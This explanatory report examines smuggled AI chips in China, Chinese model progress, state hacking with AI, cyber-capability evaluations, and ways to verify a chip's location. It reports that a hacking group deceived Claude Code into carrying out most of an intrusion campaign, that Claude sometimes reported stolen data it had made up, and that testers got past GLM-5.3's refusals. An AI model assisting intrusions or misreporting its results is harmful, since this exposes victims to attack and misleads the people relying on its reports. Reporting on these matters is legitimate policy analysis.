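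However, distillation doesn't remove the need for chips. At a thousand tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a tenth of one per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. A laboratory still has to train a large model on ordinary text before the model can learn much from such examples. Most of the exchanges with Claude also came from MiniMax and Moonshot, and few from DeepSeek. MiniMax had more than 13 million, according to Just Security, and Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

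A US State Department cable from April 2026 warned that distilled models can seem to match the original on selected tests without having its full abilities. Kimi K3 is also hard to explain by distillation alone. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, but The Information reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on a leading coding leaderboard. Some industry experts doubt that Fable could have been K3's main source, because the two models came out so close together.

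Chinese laboratories have also found ways to use less computing power. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing most of their models and learning from one another's designs helps them stay close to the leaders despite having fewer chips.

So a good Chinese model is not in itself evidence of smuggling. The official who said DeepSeek used Blackwells also said that the company had probably distilled American models. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. They also can't easily measure how much a shipment of chips improves one.

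### How much later would the models have come?

Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Smuggling, renting and distillation were all happening during that period, so the figure doesn't show how much wider the gap would be without diverted chips. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports could cut America's advantage in AI computing to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. That estimate is for legal sales and measures computing power instead of time.

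DePue's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay for a single model. He estimated that DeepSeek needed about 3,000 Blackwells to train V4-Pro and Moonshot about 4,500 to train K3, according to the Russian website iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). He is not confident in these numbers, which assume that the companies did the whole training run on Blackwells. Each run would have lasted two to three months. A Blackwell does the work of at least two H800s, so 3,000 H800s would have needed at least four to six months to train V4-Pro. Using them instead would have delayed the model by two or three months, or somewhat more.

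With 6,000 H800s, DeepSeek might have lost hardly any time. That many chips would provide only about 0.2 per cent of the computing that ChinaTalk's Zakaria estimated was available to China, including rented capacity, so the country could probably have found enough for one important model. But a laboratory also needs chips for experiments before the final run. DePue's group thinks the companies' total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions of dollars. At the group's assumed price of $70,000 each, every billion would buy about 14,000 Blackwells.

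Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide between a quarter and a third of China's AI computing power. If a laboratory's computing power doubled every year, losing a third of it would set the laboratory back seven months, and losing a quarter would set it back five. (The average gap between Chinese and American models is also seven months, but this is a coincidence.) The real delay could be shorter if the laboratory rented more chips abroad, or longer if it depended on smuggled chips more than other Chinese users do.

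Switching to Chinese chips would also take time. *Part 1*, from the newsletter aiproem, repeats a rumour that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run well on Huawei's chips. Training a model on these chips is harder than running one.

These figures suggest that diverted chips bring a new Chinese model forward by months. Without those chips, the PLA might be set back by less than that, because it can keep using V3, which is probably good enough for much of the translation and paperwork in its 2025 requests. If V4 had been late, the PLA could also have turned to the latest models from Alibaba or Zhipu. The setback would then have been the gap between V4 and the best of those models. That gap would matter most in tasks such as finding flaws in software, where the newest models are far better than last year's.

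## Do diverted chips make Chinese hacking more dangerous?

No public source has traced a smuggled chip to a Chinese cyberattack, or described an attack that Chinese hackers gave up for lack of chips. Diverted chips could still help these hackers in three ways. Hackers could use them directly, for instance to crack passwords. Chinese companies could use them to train models that are better at finding and exploiting software flaws. And a larger supply of chips could make it cheaper to run such models against many targets at once.

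China built a very large hacking programme without AI. In January 2024 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said it was bigger than those of every other major nation combined (cited in Lin (2026), *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Lin, who runs an American technology company, told the commission that groups such as Volt Typhoon, which broke into critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into telephone companies, did much of this through ordinary weaknesses in routers and ageing systems. Trying a default password doesn't require an advanced AI chip such as the H100, and Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the same commission that most major past intrusions came from lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

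Several organisations do the hacking. Lin distinguishes the PLA from the Ministry of State Security, which concentrates on foreign intelligence and long-term secret access, and from contractors, some of whom break into networks on their own initiative and sell what they find to several state customers. The known requests for restricted chips come mainly from the PLA and universities, so they provide little evidence about the computing that the ministry or its contractors use.

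### Cracking passwords

In a January 2024 notice, a Beijing-based division of the Cyberspace Force sought four servers with A100s that had to support hashcat, a password-cracking program, The New York Times reported. The notice is the clearest sign that a hacking unit wanted restricted chips, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone delivered the servers.

A well-run website stores a scrambled version of each user's password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. A computer can easily calculate the hash from the password but cannot work backwards from the hash to the password. A hacker who has stolen a file of hashes can use hashcat to guess a password, scramble the guess in the same way and check for a match. Because the guesses are independent, a graphics chip can make billions of them a second. The hacker does all of this on their own machine, after the break-in.

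An A100 is a strange choice for this work. Its main advantages are fast multiplication of large tables of numbers and very fast memory, but most hashing uses simpler cores that gaming cards also have. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 has 6,912 cores that can do the whole-number arithmetic involved, running at up to 1.4 gigahertz. The RTX 4090 gaming card has 8,192, at up to 2.5 gigahertz, so it should guess about twice as fast. The A100's faster memory would help with a few newer hashing methods that are designed to use a lot of memory.

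The United States had restricted the 4090 a few months before the notice, but Nvidia could still sell China a slightly slower version, the 4090 D, as well as older gaming cards. A unit that wanted more speed could have bought more of these cards.

Extra speed also helps hackers less than one might expect. A standard keyboard offers 95 characters, so each random character added to a password multiplies the possibilities by 95. If each of the four servers held eight A100s, the unit would be 32 times as fast as a single chip, which isn't enough to crack a password one character longer in the same time. Hackers usually start with lists of leaked passwords and likely variations on them, and the quality of the list can matter more than the speed of the chip.

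WireScreen's Costello told the Times that the unit most likely wanted the chips to help it break into password-protected accounts, and might also use them to train an AI system to hack. AI training would explain the choice of A100s much better than password cracking does. The server may have been mainly for AI, with Hashcat only one of several programs it would run. The notice is therefore good evidence that military hackers wanted these chips, but weak evidence that the chips would let them do anything new.

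### Practice networks

A cyber range is a closed imitation of a computer network where staff practise attack and defence. WireScreen thinks the cyber unit that bought Nvidia chips and American security devices together in 2023 was building one. Such a range can run mostly on ordinary processors, because the office computers and servers it imitates run on them. It needs accelerators only if AI models play the attackers or defenders.

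In March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province published a notice seeking a cyber range that had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to McFaul and Bresnick. They see the notice as a sign that the PLA is exploring Chinese models for cyber operations, but acknowledge that public documents give only a limited view of its offensive abilities.

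The system's official title was "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", which sounds more like a tool for training staff than a weapon. It wouldn't need much computing power, since one or two servers with Huawei's chips would be enough. Diverted chips would help, if at all, mostly by making the model better.

### How well Chinese models can hack

In July 2026 two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that the White House links to Blackwell servers in Thailand. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. The test results were published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact ExploitBench percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by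 a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each attack is divided into stages, which start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and end with running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The score includes credit for the earlier stages, so K3 scored 32.2 per cent without ever completing the last one.

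The 32-step attack, called "The Last Ones", tests whether a model can carry out a long operation without human help. The model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 computers and has to work through the network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six and seven of ten.

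UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is a poor guide to attacks on well-protected targets. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so an ordinary customer would get less hacking help from those models than the table shows.

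Irregular, a private security firm, had similar results. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failures better than earlier open-weight models, but Irregular could not verify that it had completed any of the problems in the hardest set.

In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is considerably better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to show which model is better. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start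 to finish on its own, so Zhipu took about four months to match it on this measure.

CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, estimates the gap at six to seven months, using an index that compares GLM-5.3's score with the level closed models had reached earlier.

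The lag has shrunk. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Other results for GLM-5.3 are less impressive. By Zhipu's own figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's later Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successes the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns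 in new tests*. The model would presumably do worse on software that was not in its training data.

Safeguards would do little to stop a state hacking group from using either Chinese model. K3 complied with the government testers' requests, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less often.

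### What diverted chips add to the models

The models with the strongest links to Blackwell chips are not the best at hacking. DePue's analysis of published weights suggests that K3 and DeepSeek's V4 used Blackwells, but the Zhipu models he examined show only the older Hopper pattern, which legal chips also leave. On AISI's simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

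Zhipu says GLM-5.3's hacking skills emerged during post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. GLM-5.3 came out only about two months after GLM-5.2. Such a large improvement in that time suggests that a company's methods and choice of training tasks matter a great deal, as well as its supply of chips, though post-training can also take a lot of computing.

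Distillation might also explain some of the differences. The Decoder suggests that K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. That fits the American accusation against Moonshot, but it is a guess. American agencies have also accused Zhipu of distillation, yet its GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Moonshot may have given K3 less practice at hacking.

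If diverted chips bring a Chinese model forward by a few months, defenders lose that time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available. If GLM-5.3 had been released later, they would have had longer to fix the flaws. Lohn cautions that installing a fix is harder than writing one. Some systems can't easily be restarted to install it, and in the meantime attackers can study the published fix to work out what the flaw was. A delay would therefore help organisations that update promptly much more than those that are slow to update.

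Delaying K3 alone would have achieved little, because the hackers would have had GLM-5.3 within weeks.

The Chinese government has been trying to limit the spread of these abilities. In October it proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had since released models with weaker offensive abilities, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest main Qwen model. These limits may make hacking harder for criminals abroad. They would not necessarily affect the PLA or the Ministry of State Security, because a company could give them a version with its full abilities. There is no public evidence that any company has done so, but Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, says that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities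 as strategic assets.

### The cost of running a model

The best evidence that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese hackers back comes from TeamT5. In August 2026, its researchers said that hackers linked to the Chinese government preferred DeepSeek's models to more powerful Chinese ones, partly because DeepSeek's were cheap to run and had weak safeguards. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

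TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that the hackers used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 says state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. AI plausibly caused some of the increase, given the timing, but the groups may also have hired more people or chosen easier targets. The researchers also could not always tell which model a group had used.

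AISI calculated that one full attempt at the 32-step attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, which depend on the model's size and efficiency and how much profit the developer wants, as well as the cost of chips.

A hacking group that wants privacy would rather run K3 itself. At one byte for each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights would need 2,800 gigabytes of memory, which would take five servers with eight H800s each. Renting those 40 chips would cost 288,000 yuan (about $43,000) a month at 10 yuan per chip-hour, the price a supplier offered a Chinese university in 2026.

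A month of K3 would be a serious expense for a small contractor. The security firm CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people that developed hacking software and sold it to at least four groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A month of K3 would cost nearly as much as the price of its cheapest sale. The cost would be minor for the PLA, which has awarded a 20 million yuan contract for chip time. So expensive computing probably limits contractors much more than it limits the state's own hackers.

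More computing can also make up for a weaker model by letting a hacker try more times. If K3 succeeds at the simulated attack one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a hacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With the best American models, about two or three attempts would be enough. The comparison is rough because one success is weak evidence of K3's true success rate, and a real company might well notice the first few failures.

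Repetition doesn't always work, either. On the same simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. In either case, a better model would have helped more than additional chips.

Some useful attacks are already so cheap that the supply of chips hardly matters. A smaller version of GLM-5.3, given public information about two known flaws, combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari reports that the model's work cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. State hackers who already rely on known flaws would find this ability useful, and a thousand such attempts would cost them less than half the price of the start-up's cheapest software.

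Nobody has estimated how much computing prices in China would rise if the diverted chips disappeared. The increase could be substantial, because these chips probably supply a large part of the country's AI computing. But hackers use a tiny share of that computing, and a state-funded group could outbid a start-up for the same server.

### Attacks that needed no smuggled chips

The best-documented AI-assisted Chinese hacking campaign used an American model. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a group it called GTG-1002, and said it was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

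The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, and they falsely told Claude that it was helping to fix security problems. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from scouting networks to assessing the value of stolen data, at up to several operations a second. Claude ran only in data centres that served Anthropic, so the group needed no AI chips of its own.

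Outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, because Claude sometimes claimed to have taken data or login details that it had made up. The hacking tools were also ordinary and freely available. In April 2026, Lohn told the commission that AI could greatly increase China's ability to break into networks, but that the danger was so far "more hypothetical than realized". Four months later, TeamT5 reported that attacks had doubled, so Lohn's judgement may already be out of date.

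Chinese hackers continued to use American models after Anthropic exposed GTG-1002. TeamT5 says a group called Slime22 posed as an engineer testing a Taiwanese technology company's security and used Claude Code to move around inside the company's systems. The start-up that CyCraft investigated asked ChatGPT, during an attack on a Western think tank, for help decrypting an employee's copied Signal messages.

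Hackers can also steal computing power. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google observed a China-linked group installing open-weight models on cloud networks the group had broken into. The models then run on the victim's chips, where no AI company can monitor them. The group may have been short of chips, but it may also have had plenty, since hackers have long used other people's computers to hide their location. Google has not seen any group run a completely automated campaign. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

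These cases probably make American models look more important than they are. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because it could see the group's activity on its own service. If the same group had run DeepSeek on a private server in China, outsiders would have learned of it only through a lucky find, such as the logs that TeamT5 obtained. The public record therefore can't show what share of Chinese AI-assisted hacking runs on chips inside China, or how many of those chips are smuggled.

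That share may well grow. Charles Li says that Western models are "highly sought-after" among Chinese hackers but take much more effort to misuse. As the safeguards on Western models improve, hackers have more reason to run Chinese models themselves. Doing so would require more chips in China, though only a few servers per group.

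## How can a chip's location be checked?

Export papers record where a seller shipped a chip, but not where it is a year later. To find that out, officials or auditors can visit the data centre, look around it by video or tell the owner to send the chip in. If the chip is running and has an internet connection, they can also check remotely by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the computer that sent the message.

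The idea is older than the export controls. Researchers designed many early schemes to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data to a cheaper country in breach of contract. Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) summarised two techniques for locating internet users and servers that might misreport where they are. In 2024 Brass and Aarne proposed using the method on AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works.

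### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number. It combines the number with a secret key stored in its hardware to produce a signature that nobody could produce without the key.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the landmark stops the clock when it arrives.
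4. The landmark checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them.

Engineers call this kind of proof of identity "attestation", and it is already in commercial use. Intel offers a service that remotely attests Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, though it isn't meant to locate them (Intel, 2026).

The signature proves which chip replied, and the response time limits how far that chip can be from the landmark. Without the signature, a smuggler could put any computer next to the landmark to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The random number has to be new each time because, if the smuggler could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance and the computer next to the landmark could send the signature as soon as the number arrived.

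Most accelerators can't run this exchange by themselves, according to an unsigned implementation plan also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The server's ordinary processor has to carry the messages between the chip and the landmark. That processor must only pass signatures along, because if it could read the secret key, someone could copy the key to a computer in another country. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that stronger physical protection for the key would make the results much more trustworthy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying a chip by the characteristics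 of its hardware instead.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance that the signal could cover in the time:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a valid reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The chip is probably much closer, because network equipment adds delays and cables seldom run straight. Signing takes time too, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. If a chip takes 20 milliseconds to sign, the limit will be more than 2,000 km even if the chip is right beside the landmark.

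Radio waves and the laser links between satellites travel at about 300,000 km a second, the speed of light in a vacuum, which is faster than light travels in fibre. To set a limit that holds for any signal, a verifier has to use this higher speed, and the same 10 milliseconds then gives a maximum distance of 1,500 km.

### What a fast reply rules out

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, just across the border from a landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If the landmark receives a genuine reply after five milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer, at about 2,000 km, so the reply must arrive in under 13 milliseconds to rule it out. A chip in Johor should easily be able to reply in that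 time.

Timing a chip's replies can show that it is outside China but not that it is inside, because a slow reply doesn't necessarily come from far away. A 40-millisecond reply might come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Johor if the network were congested or used an indirect route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. They also give an average delay of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the delay between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

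The assumed signal speed affects how many honest owners pass the test. Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit becomes 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai, so the test can no longer rule out China and the same chip would fail. After applying the vacuum speed to real network delays, Brass and Aarne guess that the test could fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

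A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip. Landmarks close to the big data centres let a verifier use the stricter speed without failing many innocent customers.

### Several landmarks

Each landmark's result puts the chip inside a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 8 milliseconds and to one in Bangkok in 12. Because the signals can't travel faster than light does in fibre, the chip must be within 800 km of Singapore and 1,200 km of Bangkok. The two cities are about 1,400 km apart, so the chip can't be in either. The overlap covers much of peninsular Malaysia, the far south of Thailand and part of Sumatra. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could narrow the area further.

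*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested location checks on a rented cloud server by timing its replies to 169 internet probes around the world. The timings were consistent with the server's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false ones. One probe reported a reply too fast to be physically possible, because its operator had registered the wrong location for it. The software discarded that reading because it conflicted with the others. Such an error would be much harder to spot with only two or three probes.

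The implementation plan suggests timing each chip about 20 times from every landmark and keeping only the fastest reply. Congestion can only delay a reply, so the fastest one is the best guide to distance. The landmarks would also time one another regularly to learn how delay relates to distance on their region's networks. This gives tighter estimates than the speed of light does, but they are statistical, so a chip with an unusually good connection could be farther away than estimated. The plan therefore recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and treating a chip as suspicious only if the results stay odd.

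With methods like these, researchers have located computers to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to place most data centres in the right country, though perhaps not those near a border. Johor, for example, is so close to Singapore that it would be hard to tell the two apart by timing alone. This hardly matters for American export controls, because officials need to know whether the chip is in China.

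The chip can also do the timing itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that contacts a landmark, works out its own location and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would suit owners who want to keep their data centres' locations private, but it would also let a smuggler cheat by setting up fake landmarks in the same building as the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that the landmarks would then have to prove their identity to the chip as well.

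### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A rudimentary version of the signed-reply method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier might be able to rent much of the network. Two people told Reuters that Google also tracks the locations of its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

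Nvidia's system is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly as a tool for managing data centres. It has been generally available since May 2026 and is free. A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings on power use, temperature, workload, memory and faults, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can see an inventory of chips grouped by site. Nvidia says the agent can't change anything on the server, and it has published the code so that customers can check.

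Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent also collects signed measurements of each chip's configuration. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the chip is a genuine Nvidia product and nobody has tampered with its configuration. A pass doesn't by itself show where the chip is.

Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location by measuring the delay in communicating with the company's own servers. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that this can indicate the country a chip is in, with accuracy comparable to other internet-based services. Nvidia's May 2026 technical description covers the daily integrity check in some detail but doesn't mention measuring delays. The company also hasn't explained how it will verify locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per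 i neocloud esteri* (2026).

It is therefore unclear whether Fleet Intelligence times the chip's signed reply, as Brass and Aarne propose, or only the agent's connection. If it times only the connection, the result shows where the agent is running, and a dishonest operator could run the agent in Malaysia while passing along signed measurements from a chip in China.

The software works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only on the last two. That leaves out the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips that Hsu admitted smuggling. The hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Intel's service already attests H100s.

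By the end of November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia ships millions of AI chips a year, so most of them are outside the system. The total should grow once Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to use the tool, but it has not said when that will happen. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies reportedly already have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips.

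Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. In some cases, then, an operator may have a map of its chips that neither Nvidia nor the American government can see unless the operator shares it.

### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne originally estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They assumed it would need at most several dozen landmark servers. A few would be enough for a continent far from China, such as South America, while cities in East Asia might need one each. They roughly estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years.

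More recent estimates are much higher. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware (the chip's built-in software) at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That landmark range matches the cost of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, figures that Transformer attributes to IAPS. The newer estimate includes more landmarks and a running cost about four times the top of the old range. Nobody has yet run a landmark network for AI chips, and a government that wanted secure servers might pay more.

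Even $12.5 million a year would buy only about 450 chips at the price in the Thai smuggling case, around $28,000 each. Spread over a million exported chips, it would come to $12.50 a chip. The estimates exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail the test, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers. Still, CSET concluded in September 2026 that a signal-based system would be the cheapest way to verify location, according to Infobae.

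The timing method doesn't seem to require new hardware, at least on recent chips. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. That may be optimistic, because someone would also have to persuade data centres around the world to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls.

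### GPS, inspectors and cameras

GPS is far more precise than timing, often to within a few metres, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who did it with equipment that cost about $200.

Avellar and Grunewald rate several other methods that don't rely on signals from the chip. Their ratings are judgements, since few of these methods have a track record with AI chips.

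| Method | Likely effectiveness | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Hand over records |
| On-site inspection | High | Let inspectors in |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Allow cameras in the server rooms |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Film whatever the auditor asks to see |
| Random return request | High | Remove a chip and ship it |
| Timed replies | High | Let the chip exchange messages with landmarks |

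An inspector can visit the site, read a sample of serial numbers and compare them with a list of what should be there. BIS often lacks a good list, because its records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, but not which chips are at a particular site today. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Serial number stickers are also easy to move to another machine, as was done with a hair dryer in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading the stickers first and then checking a powered-on chip's identity using its secret key. This check uses the same signature as the timing method, but the inspector knows where the machine is from standing next to it.

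Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice, because the owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle.

Inspecting a data centre by camera saves auditors the cost of travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in tamper-evident cases to watch nuclear material between visits. In a data centre, each camera could use its own secret key to prove that its pictures came from it, and a second camera could record anyone who interfered with it. For a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code that the auditor has just chosen. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute an old recording or an AI-generated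 video, though software might eventually generate video fast enough to respond to them.

Inspectors and cameras can check only known sites. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on routine inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, a visit to a data centre in Malaysia can show that chips are missing, but not where they went.

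In a random return request, the owner sends the chip to the inspectors. BIS would pick a serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Staff would check that it was genuine and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. The short deadline is meant to catch owners whose chips are abroad. A smuggler could still meet it, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only about four hours. But the smuggler would have to remove the right chip from a working server in China and get it through customs for each request, which would be risky and very inconvenient.

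### How many chips to check

An inspector can find out whether many chips are missing by checking a random sample. If 5 per cent of a large fleet is missing, a chip chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of being there. The chance that two chosen chips are both there is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. For 59 chips, it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So checking 59 random chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

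The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. If 20 per cent of the chips were missing, 14 checks would give the same 95 per cent chance, but if only 1 per cent were missing, it would take 299. The checks can be spread out, and ten a month would pass 59 within six months.

For this to work, the inspector has to choose the chips from a complete list, and each check has to establish that the chip is there. Checking 59 chips in different servers would reveal much more than checking all eight chips in each of seven or eight servers, because smugglers tend to move whole servers.

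Sampling detects bulk smuggling well but is poor at catching the small diversions that could matter to a military laboratory. Five per cent of a 20,000-chip fleet is 1,000 chips, but the PLA laboratory that advertised for H100s in 2025 wanted only sixteen. If sixteen chips were missing from that fleet, an inspector would have to check about 3,400 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. The timing method has an advantage here because a computer can check all 20,000 automatically every day.

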